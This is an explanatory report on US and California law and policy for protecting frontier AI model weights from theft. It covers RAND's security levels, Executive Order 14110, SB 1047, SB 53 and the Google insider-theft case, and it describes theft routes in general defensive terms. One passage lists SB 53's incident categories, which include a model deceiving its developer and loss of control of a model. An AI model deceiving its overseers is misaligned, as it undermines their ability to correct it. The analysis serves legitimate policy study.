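# US and California Law and Policy on Protecting Frontier AI Model Weights from Theft

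## What are model weights, and how might they be stolen?

Model weights are the numerical parameters of an AI model, which are set during training and determine the model's output for a given input. The weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable general models, fill terabytes of storage, but they are data, so anyone who copies them has the model. Four American measures address the risk of theft. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's governor vetoed the state's SB 1047 in September 2024. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. America's AI Action Plan, a federal policy document from July 2025, does not bind companies.

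Model weights are an attractive target because a thief who copies them gets the results of training without paying for it. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The weights also reflect training data gathered over years and many improvements to training methods. To use the copy, the thief needs the model's architecture, the structure that exists before training begins, though it may be possible to work this out from the weights. The thief also needs computers to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

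The developer also cannot control how a stolen copy is used. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor what users ask, refuse some requests and close accounts, but it has no such control over a copy on someone else's machine.

A developer cannot get stolen weights back. The thief takes a copy and leaves the original in place, so the company may not notice the theft for months, and by then the thief could have made any number of copies. RAND counts at least one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the best models of its day leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta language model in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

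The size of model weights helps defenders. Terabytes take time to move, and a company can watch for large transfers or limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. These measures don't protect the model's architecture, which an engineer can memorize.

### Four ways to lose control of weights

In an outside break-in, an attacker with no legitimate access enters through a software flaw, a stolen password or a compromised supplier, then copies the weights out of the systems that hold them, which is called exfiltration. The most serious attackers of this kind are advanced persistent threats, which are skilled, well funded, patient and often states. RAND notes that most of them stay inside a network for years before anyone discovers them.

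Insiders, such as employees and contractors with legitimate access, can steal, leak or tamper with whatever their work lets them reach, and defences against outside attackers do little to stop them. Developers can reduce this risk by giving fewer people access to the weights, requiring those people to work through software that doesn't let them take a full copy, and recording what they do.

A foreign state can recruit an employee or get its own candidate hired, which combines a government's resources with an employee's access. RAND lists bribery, extortion and "candidate placement" among the methods. This is harder for a company to detect than ordinary insider theft, because most of the evidence, such as a payment abroad or a threat to relatives, is in places that an intelligence service can search but an employer can't.

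Deliberately publishing weights is not theft. The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights for anyone to download, and RAND observes that there is then no value in securing particular copies. The result for misuse is much the same as after a leak, since anyone can run the model without supervision. But because the developer chose to publish the weights, a rule against theft does not restrict publication unless its drafters decide otherwise.

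### RAND's routes, attackers and levels

RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 attack vectors, or routes to the weights, in nine categories. Some are routine concerns for any security team, such as unpatched software and guessed passwords. Others include eavesdropping on the faint signals that equipment gives off, planting devices, armed break-ins and military takeover. One category is specific to AI and includes distillation, in which an attacker trains a new model on the original model's answers to imitate it without accessing its weights.

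RAND included a route in the list if there was evidence of its use in the real world, if most of the experts who commented thought it nascent but likely, or if several of them reported uses that are not public. The experts then scored how feasible each route was for five classes of attacker, which RAND calls operational capacity categories, OC1 to OC5. Each class has all the abilities of those below it. Eight of the 38 routes were probably infeasible for the three weakest classes but feasible for at least one of the two strongest.

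Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, answer to the five classes.

| Level | Attacks the system should withstand | Who mounts them |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts (OC1) | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attempts (OC2) | Individual professionals; capable groups on a low-priority job |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
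| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | State-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions (OC5) | The most capable states, on a handful of targets |

RAND's security levels first address insider threats at SL3. A developer at SL2 encrypts its weights, stores them on servers rather than laptops, and has outsiders test its defences, but RAND calls insiders one of the biggest remaining risks for such a system. SL3 adds an insider threat program, tight control over who can access the weights, and interfaces that make copying them difficult. SL4, the first level designed to defend against state agencies, adds occasional integrity tests for employees and vetting of investors.

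RAND says a system at SL5, the highest level, "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart its attackers, a more cautious wording than the "can likely thwart" it uses for the four lower levels. Apart from the copies in production use, an SL5 system's weights are kept on a network with no outside connection, behind eight independent layers of security. In mid-2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and expected that developers would need help from the national security community to reach it.

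The experts agreed about the lower security levels but disagreed about the higher ones. Some thought SL3 was enough protection against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought any number above the low tens was unsafe, while others thought limiting access that much was unnecessary or unworkable. The upper levels are therefore best read as informed guesses, and RAND says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

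The 2024 study did not assign companies to levels, and the newest evidence of where the leading developers stand is indirect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the scale to the techniques and know-how behind AI systems, which can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. In the full text, RAND says that the measures at the lower levels match good industry practice, which most frontier developers "might already be implementing". That statement is tentative and concerns secrets other than weights. Controls on insiders begin at the third level in both scales, so a developer could have the lower-level measures in place and still be vulnerable to theft by its own staff.

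### The law that already applied

Stealing weights was a crime before any of the four measures existed. Under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, stealing trade secrets for anyone's commercial benefit carries up to ten years in prison per count (section 1832 of the federal criminal code). The maximum rises to fifteen years if the thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agents (section 1831). A company can also sue over stolen trade secrets under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016.

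The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to exceed authorized access. It applies more clearly to outside hackers than to insiders. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not exceed their access merely by misusing files they are allowed to open. An engineer who copies weights they are allowed to open for their job may therefore fall outside that part of the Act, and the case would then rest on trade-secret law.

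All these laws target the thief. They come closest to imposing a duty on the victim in the definition of a trade secret, which requires the owner to have taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret. A careless company risks losing its case, but only after the theft, and no agency checks its security beforehand. A separate RAND study of how the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors enforce security identified four elements of a working regime: capable institutions, security requirements, verification of compliance, and enforcement. For model weights, the older laws provided only enforcement, and it was directed at thieves rather than at the companies holding the weights.

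The case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, is an example of insider theft. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. In the same period, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began founding another. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

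The documents described Google's custom AI chips, its graphics-processor systems, a specialized network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The department's account does not mention model weights. The documents Ding took might have helped a company build a supercomputer for training large models, but the company would still have had to train them.

A grand jury indicted Ding in March 2024, and a second indictment in February 2025 brought the charges to seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. A San Francisco jury convicted him on all fourteen in January 2026. On August 20, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts and let the theft counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Ding had applied to a government talent program in Shanghai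 and had written of helping China match the international level in computing power, but the judge found the evidence suggested only that "he developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

On September 1, former Google engineer Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The Justice Department is appealing its loss on the espionage counts, and in October the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company and four other Chinese firms (ABC News, 2026, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*). Ding is also appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company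 sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

If the acquittal survives, prosecutors will find it hard to use section 1831 against an insider who seeks a foreign government's favour without acting on its orders. The uploads went on for about eleven months, and neither offence required Google to detect them sooner.

According to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026), the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer in October 2026. Prosecutors accuse the engineer of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, but the company saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights.

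### The voluntary commitments of July 2023

The first federal text in which the government asked developers to guard their own weights was a set of eight commitments that the White House announced on July 21, 2023. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had accepted the commitments, which the law firm Jones Day described as non-binding in *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023). The third, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), reads: "Invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights".

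The text under that heading is more concrete. Companies will treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, limit access to people whose job requires it, and set up a "robust insider threat detection program" comparable to the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets. They will also store and work with the weights in "an appropriately secure environment". The document doesn't set a test for what counts as robust or appropriate, or name anyone to apply one.

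The word "unreleased" excludes open-weight models from the promise. But it describes the weights, so on a plain reading, a model that millions of people use through a website still has unreleased weights as long as the developer keeps the file to itself. A scope clause also limits the promise to generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, and the White House names GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. The promise therefore did not cover the most capable models that the signatories then had on the market.

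The commitment on weights refers to cybersecurity and insiders but not to foreign states. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* reports that Paul Nakasone, the head of the National Security Agency, and Nathaniel Fick, the US cyberspace ambassador, had warned that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models. It adds that the government had already briefed the main laboratories on cybersecurity.

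Google made its promise three months after Ding's last uploads and five months before he moved the files to his own computer. The promise covered weights and Ding was taking something else, so a company could have kept it fully and still missed him. The signatories intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

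## What did Executive Order 14110 ask developers to report?

On October 30, 2023, President Biden followed the voluntary commitments of July 2023 with a mandatory reporting requirement. Section 4.2(a)(i) of *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring information from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, dual-use foundation models. These are large general models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The requirement had three clauses and applied "on an ongoing basis".

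Clause (A), on training, required a company to report its current and planned work on such models, including the physical and cybersecurity protections meant to keep the training process intact "against sophisticated threats". The concern is tampering, because an attacker who can alter the training data or code can plant a flaw in the finished model without stealing anything.

Clause (B) required companies to report who owned the model weights, who possessed them, and what physical and cybersecurity measures protected them. The owner and the possessor can be different companies, since a developer may keep its weights on a cloud provider's machines, and a thief only has to get into one place that holds a copy. Clause (B) omits the phrase "sophisticated threats", which appears in clause (A), so it did not specify what class of attacker companies should consider when describing their defences.

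Clause (C) required companies to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Companies also had to describe what they had done in response, including steps to "strengthen overall model security".

Another provision required anyone who acquired or held a very large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. The government would also have learned from these reports where frontier weights were likely to be.

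### Which models counted

The order left the Commerce Department to set the technical thresholds and provided interim ones until it did. The reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. The threshold for computing clusters was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size running at full capacity would reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

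These thresholds were high for the time. In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security estimated in the Federal Register (2024) that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and that the lowest computing threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". The duty was therefore aimed at the next generation of models, like the July commitments. It went further than the commitments by requiring companies to report their plans, so the government would learn about a model before its weights existed.

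### A duty to report, with no minimum

Section 4.2 set no minimum level of security. A company that kept its weights on a poorly guarded server would have complied if it accurately reported this to the Commerce Department. The section did not tell the department to grade the answers or order improvements. Of the four elements that RAND found in working security regimes, the order provided an institution and some information, but it set no security requirements, so there was no compliance with them to verify or enforce.

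The word "insider" does not appear anywhere in the order. The voluntary July commitments had included an insider threat detection program, so the order's compulsory text was narrower on this point. A company describing its "cybersecurity measures" would probably mention limits on which employees can open the weights. It could leave out background checks on those employees, which are not ordinarily considered physical or cybersecurity measures.

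Section 5.2(d) of the order, on intellectual property, comes closest to addressing insider theft. It directed the Department of Homeland Security to assign staff to collect reports of AI-related theft, investigate cases that affected national security, and write guidance for companies. Stealing a model's weights would count as AI-related theft whether the thief was an insider or an outsider. But apart from the guidance, this work begins after the theft.

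The order also does not name foreign espionage against developers as a subject. Under section 4.2(c), its provision on foreigners and computing power, American cloud companies would have to report foreign customers who rented machines to train large models that could help in cyberattacks. That addresses a foreign group building its own model, not a foreign service stealing an existing one.

### Published weights

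The order dealt separately with the deliberate publication of model weights. Section 4.6 described "substantial benefits to innovation" and substantial security risks when anyone can download a model's weights. It did not restrict publication, but it told the Commerce Department to consult the public and report to the president within 270 days.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that did the work, published its *Recommendations* in July 2024. It found too little evidence either to restrict open-weight models at that point or to rule out restrictions permanently. NTIA advised the government to collect evidence on specific risks, compare it with preset thresholds, and act if one was crossed. Because harm from an open-weight model is hard to undo after release, NTIA wanted officials to watch the best closed models as an early sign of what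 open ones would soon be able to do. It called the time open models take to catch up the "policymaking runway". It also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks.

The reporting duty applies to dual-use foundation models, and the order's definition of these requires "at least tens of billions of parameters". NTIA observed that by mid-2024 Meta's Llama 3 8B, with about 8 billion, was beating the company's older 70-billion-parameter model on a number of benchmarks. Within nine months of the order, its size requirement had started to exclude capable models.

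### The survey and the proposed rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security first carried out the duty on January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, by sending a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developers of such models. In September it proposed a permanent rule.

Under the proposal, a company would email the bureau every quarter if it had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations, or planned one in the next six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct any incomplete answers, and seven days to respond to any follow-up. A company that no longer had anything to report would still have to confirm this for seven quarters.

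The security questions repeated clauses (A) and (B) of the order almost word for word. A fourth topic, which was new and open-ended, covered other information about safety and reliability, or about "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security". The bureau could have used it to ask about insiders, though the proposal doesn't mention them. In the explanatory text, the bureau wrote that one purpose of the reports was to check that adequate safeguards existed against the theft or misuse of models by "foreign adversaries or non-state actors".

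The bureau expected reporting to take companies a combined 5,000 hours a year, roughly the working time of two or three people. It accepted comments on the proposed rule until October 11, 2024. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, still listed the rule as proposed that November, and the department did not finalize it before the order was revoked. The survey is therefore the only known round of reporting. By law, the government must keep the survey answers confidential unless the president decides that secrecy harms the national defense, so outsiders cannot tell how well the companies were guarding their weights.

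### The argument over the Defense Production Act

The order based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 Korean War statute that lets the president direct industry toward national defense. Section 705 allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the Act. Congress specified that this includes studies of how well American industry can support national defense. Executive Order 13603 had earlier delegated the section 705 power to the Commerce Department. Because that power covers collecting information, it helps explain why the order required only reports. A minimum security standard would probably have needed a different legal basis.

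Republicans in Congress and free-market policy groups called this a misuse of the Act. At a March 2024 House subcommittee hearing titled "White House Overreach on AI", they argued that the Act exists to secure supplies the country needs for its defense, and that the administration was using it to supervise an industry with no shortage to fix.

The department replied in the Federal Register that makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already build AI models into their products. It said the government could not rely on a model that hostile actors might disable or manipulate, so it needed to know how developers protected their models. Officials also presented the reporting requirement as routine. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), Under Secretary Alan Estevez said the requirement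 would help the government understand "the capabilities and security of our most advanced AI systems", and linked it to the bureau's long history of surveying defense industries.

The text of section 705 supports the department's position better than the critics', at least for a single survey. The critics' objection is stronger against a permanent quarterly reporting duty, which is harder to describe as an industry study. The revocation left the question unresolved.

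### Draft guidance on theft and insiders

The most detailed federal text on weight theft from this period was voluntary guidance. The order had told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidelines for developers of dual-use foundation models. NIST's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), drafted NIST AI 800-1.

The third of seven objectives in the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) is "Manage the risks of model theft". The draft recommends that developers estimate what each kind of attacker could do, hire testers to try to break in, and consider insiders who act alone or with an outside attacker. It also recommends limiting access to the weights within the company and guarding against the exfiltration of large amounts of data. A developer whose model would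 be dangerous if stolen should "adjust or halt further development" until it has the risk of theft under control.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute published a second draft of its guidelines in January 2025, after more than 70 experts commented on the first, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), renames the objective to "Protect the model from unauthorized access (if necessary)". It keeps the advice on halting development and adds two-party control, which prevents one person from acting on the weights alone.

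The new title does not clearly cover insiders. The drafters explain in a footnote that "unauthorized access" generally means intrusion by someone with no permission to use the system at all, as distinct from misuse of legitimate access. Read literally, that leaves out staff with legitimate access, a gap similar to the one *Van Buren* left in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The recommendations under the heading do cover insiders, so the drafters can hardly have intended the gap. In its comment letter *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy research group, asked for additions to the practices on insider threats.

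Comments on AI 800-1 closed on March 15, 2025, and NIST does not seem to have published a later version. A March 2026 presentation by NIST (2026) lists AI 800-2, 800-3 and 800-4 among its guidelines and publications, but not 800-1.

### The memorandum on foreign spies

The administration finally named both spies and insiders in a memorandum on AI and national security, which the order had also called for. The Biden administration issued the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that October. It judged in section 3.2 that foreign states "almost certainly" aim to obtain the results of American AI work, and it listed the methods such states had used before: research collaborations, investment schemes, insider threats and advanced cyber espionage.

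The resulting tasks went to agencies and gave companies no new duties. The National Security Council's staff and the Director of National Intelligence had 90 days to recommend changes to intelligence priorities that would help agencies better spot threats to AI developers. The Director had 180 days to list the most plausible ways for foreign actors to disrupt or compromise the AI supply chain. The committee that reviews foreign investments was to consider whether a deal would give a foreign actor access to the technical secrets behind powerful models. An employer cannot see some kinds of recruitment, and these tasks were a more suitable response to those than a company's report on its own defences.

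The first deadline fell on January 22, 2025, two days after the Biden administration left office, and the second in April. President Trump issued a separate memorandum on AI for national security in June 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

### The export rule

In its last week, the administration went further, using export-control law instead of the order. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Bureau of Industry and Security issued in January 2025, required a license to send abroad the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted open-weight models. It also set security conditions for storing controlled weights in other countries.

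The rule set something like a minimum level of security for copies of weights held abroad, but it did not change how developers had to protect weights kept on American servers. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind it and would not enforce it in the meantime.

### The revocation

The July 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, and President Trump revoked it through Executive Order 14148 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later, he told agencies to review everything they had done under the revoked order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy.

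The standing duty to report on weights ended when the order was revoked, because the only rule that would have made it permanent was still a proposal. The Defense Production Act and the earlier order delegating the Act's powers remained in force, so the Commerce Department could still have sent developers another survey, but it no longer had instructions to do so. The federal review of frontier models that President Trump set up in June 2026, under Executive Order 14409, is voluntary, according to the Congressional Research Service.

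## How do California's vetoed bill and its 2025 law differ on theft?

California's legislature passed SB 1047 while Executive Order 14110 was in force. The bill would have required developers to protect their weights, which the order did not do. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish a description of their security and follow it. State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote both bills.

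### The duty in SB 1047

The vetoed bill applied mainly to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Section 22603(a)(1), reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), required developers, before training began, to put in place "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" against unauthorized access, misuse and unsafe modification. These protections had to be appropriate to the model's risks, "including from advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors".

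The federal order's clause on weights has no equivalent to that last phrase. A foreign intelligence service easily meets the bill's definition of an advanced persistent threat.

The provision did not mention insiders. If an engineer with permission to open the weights stole them, it is not clear that this would count as "unauthorized access", and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has the same problem. But the duty also covered misuse, and "administrative" protections would ordinarily include limits on who can reach the weights. A developer that planned only for outside hackers would have had trouble arguing that its protections were reasonable.

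The duty covered only copies the developer controlled, so it did not require anyone to secure weights already published. Another requirement, the ability to shut a model down, had the same limit and would not have helped against a stolen copy.

According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, the bill did not prescribe how developers should achieve adequate cybersecurity. They had to consider industry best practices and guidance from bodies such as NIST, whose draft on misuse risk covered model theft. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could compare its safety and security protocol with those of developers of similarly powerful models. This would have put pressure on a company whose security was worse than its peers', but less pressure on companies if security was weak across the industry.

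### Reports, audits and penalties

A developer had to report a safety incident to the state attorney general within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it had happened. Incidents included the theft, unauthorized access or "escape" of model weights, if the event "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm", even if no such harm had occurred. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

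Under the vetoed bill, an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year from January 2026, including with the security duty. The auditor would have had access to unredacted material, as would the attorney general on request. A senior executive would also have had to sign an annual statement of compliance.

The maximum fine for a first violation was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30 percent for later violations. For a model that had just crossed the $100 million threshold, the maximums would be about $10 million and $30 million. A court could impose these fines only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, harm to property, or theft or misappropriation of property, or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety.

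Stolen weights are arguably misappropriated property, so under the vetoed bill a developer whose poor security led to a theft might have faced a fine before anyone was hurt. A court could also have read the phrase to mean thefts that a model commits, as an Assembly committee later summarized it. The attorney general could have sought a court order against a violation without showing any of these harms.

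### The objection about determined states

The Effective Altruism Forum post *A Major Flaw in SP1047 re APTs and Sophisticated Threat Actors* criticizes the bill's security clause. It argues that no one can keep a patient, dedicated adversary out of a network, because software has flaws and people make mistakes. In its view, the bill would have made AI companies responsible for something they couldn't do, while security vendors continued to disclaim liability in their contracts for products that failed. The post adds that attackers could use the mandatory auditor to get in, since few employees would hesitate to open an attachment from their auditor.

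Commenters replied that the bill penalized companies for inadequate protection, not for being breached. A company with appropriate safeguards would not have broken the law even if a nation-state got past them. The post's author answered that investigators would almost certainly blame the company after a breach.

The reply is the better reading of the text. The post quotes a version of the clause without the word "reasonable", which is in AGORA's copy, and its version of the fines lacks the condition about harm. *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger Zvi, also describes reasonable care as the default common-law standard, which does not require developers to prevent every harm. Still, the author's worry about hindsight has some merit. Some of the experts RAND interviewed shared this pessimism about determined states, and if such a state had stolen a company's weights, a court judging the company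 would have had no settled standard to apply.

### Who took sides, and why Newsom vetoed it

The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill. Anthropic told Newsom that the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, while OpenAI opposed it and argued that frontier AI needed federal rules because of its implications for national security. The San Francisco Public Press article *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reports that 165 companies and organizations registered opposition.

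Newsom's stated reasons for the veto had little to do with theft. In his veto message, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Wiener that California had a role in regulating national security risks.

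### What SB 53 requires instead

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Wiener drew on the report for SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists provisions of the vetoed bill that the new law left out, including the duty to have cybersecurity protections in place before training, the yearly audits and the fines tied to computing costs.

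Weight security remains in the 2025 law as one item in a list of ten. Section 22757.12(a), in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously ..." a frontier AI framework. Under item (7), the framework must describe the developer's approach to "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorized modification or transfer "by internal or external parties".

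The 2025 law's phrase "internal or external" improves on SB 1047 by clearly covering insiders. "Transfer" also suits the problem better than "access", since an engineer may have permission to open a file but not to send it abroad. The provision does not mention foreign states or advanced persistent threats, so a developer can decide which attackers its security should withstand.

The law sets no minimum security standard. The Assembly committee wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company could address item (7) with a framework that commits it to stopping criminals and opportunistic employees but doesn't cover employees recruited by a foreign intelligence service.

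The framework requirement applies only to developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. When the law was signed, the Public Press counted five Bay Area companies above its thresholds: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. A smaller company with a frontier model must report critical safety incidents, but it does not have to publish anything about how it guards its weights. The penalties section covers only large developers, so it sets no penalty for a smaller company that fails to report an incident.

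### The meaning of "unreleased"

SB 53 doesn't define "unreleased", and this leaves some doubt about models that a company offers only as an online service.

One part of the law suggests that offering the service counts as release. A developer that deploys a model must publish a report that includes the model's "release date", and deploying includes making the model available for others to use. If "release" has the same meaning in item (7), the duty to describe security ends on the day a model goes on sale.

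As with the July 2023 voluntary commitments, the weights are better read as unreleased until the developer publishes them. If the drafters had meant only models not yet offered to customers, they could have used their defined term "deploy". That narrower reading would also exclude the weights of the most capable models on the market, which are among those a thief would most want. But no one has to settle the question until the attorney general brings a case over it.

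### Redactions and fines

Developers may redact a published framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

Some secrecy makes sense, since a detailed account of how a company guards its weights would help anyone planning to steal them. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups argued that even explaining redactions was worse than not requiring sensitive disclosures at all. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general read the unredacted protocol. SB 53 has no equivalent provision, so officials might never see the passages most relevant to theft.

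A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a compliant framework, breaks its own framework, makes a prohibited false statement or fails to report an incident. The amount depends on the severity of the violation, and only the attorney general can sue. The trade groups called the penalty excessive for what might be a paperwork error. For a company with annual revenue above $500 million, a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of that revenue.

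| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Security duty | Reasonable protections, in place before training | Publish a framework and comply with it |
| Attackers named | Advanced persistent threats, other sophisticated actors | "Internal or external parties" |
| Theft that has hurt no one | Report within 72 hours if it demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm | No report required |
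| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| State access to unredacted text | Attorney general, on request | No express right |
| Maximum fine | 10%, then 30%, of training compute cost, under conditions | $1 million per violation |

### An engineer and a foreign state

Suppose an engineer at a large developer copies the weights of an unreleased frontier model and gives them to a foreign intelligence service. The company discovers the theft a month later. As far as anyone knows, the foreign service has not used the model to harm anyone.

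Under SB 1047, the company would arguably have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general. The incident is plainly theft of model weights, so the duty to report would have depended on whether it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. It probably would have if the model could help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, told the Public Press that someone with full control of a stolen model can train its safeguards away. For a less capable model, the company could have argued that the risk had hardly changed.

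Reporting the theft would not have been an admission of guilt. If the company had reasonable protections and the engineer defeated them, the company would not have violated its security duty. But the attorney general would have known about the theft and could have asked for the company's protocol and latest audit.

Under SB 53, the company does not have to tell the state, because exfiltration of a frontier model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The theft fits none of the other kinds of incident, which are harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, loss of control of a model causing death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A separate rule requires disclosure to a suitable authority within 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but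 only if the risk comes from a critical safety incident.

If the foreign service later used the stolen model in an attack that killed someone, the company would have 15 days to report the incident after discovering it. The company would first have to learn that its model was involved, which could be very hard if the copy was running on another government's computers.

The company might still face a penalty for the theft itself if it had not followed the security practices in its framework. But the attorney general would need to find out about the theft some other way.

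### How the reporting duty narrowed

An earlier version of SB 53 was broader than the final law. The bill's July 8, 2025 text, summarized in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis of *SB 53* (2025), counted any unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of a foundation model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if it caused no harm and did not increase the risk of harm. The draft was stricter than SB 1047 on this point. The committee's amendments that month did not change the wording.

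The Assembly made the change in a floor amendment on September 5, a date that LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) confirms. The committee's September analysis says the bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns". Its list of changes includes limiting certain categories of incident to "those that actually result in harm". The same amendments removed the independent audits due to start in 2030 and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

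It is less clear who asked for the change on weights. Wiener's communications director told the Public Press that the amendments came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. At the September 11 hearing, Adam Billen of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, also described negotiations with the governor's administration and other stakeholders (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). Wiener said he could not recall many details, and his office would not say who was behind individual edits.

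Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks, criticized the result. She told the Public Press that exfiltration should be "a huge, huge red flag" because it makes the whole model insecure, which leads to injuries. Her point is hard to answer because, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* explains, incident reporting lets governments step in before events escalate into catastrophe, but SB 53 delays the report of stolen weights until someone has been injured or killed.

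The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, must produce anonymized summaries of them every year, starting in January 2027. Weight thefts could have occurred even if a summary lists none.

### Employees who report and employees who leak

Both the vetoed bill and the 2025 law protect some employees who pass information about their employer to the authorities. Neither protects the engineer in the example, because a foreign intelligence service is not a permitted recipient.

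SB 1047 would have protected employees who reported a developer to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner, if they had reasonable cause to believe it was violating its duties, including the duty to secure its models. The protection would also have covered corporate officers, and contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks. For example, it would have covered a security contractor who told the state that the weights were badly guarded and had reasonable cause to think so.

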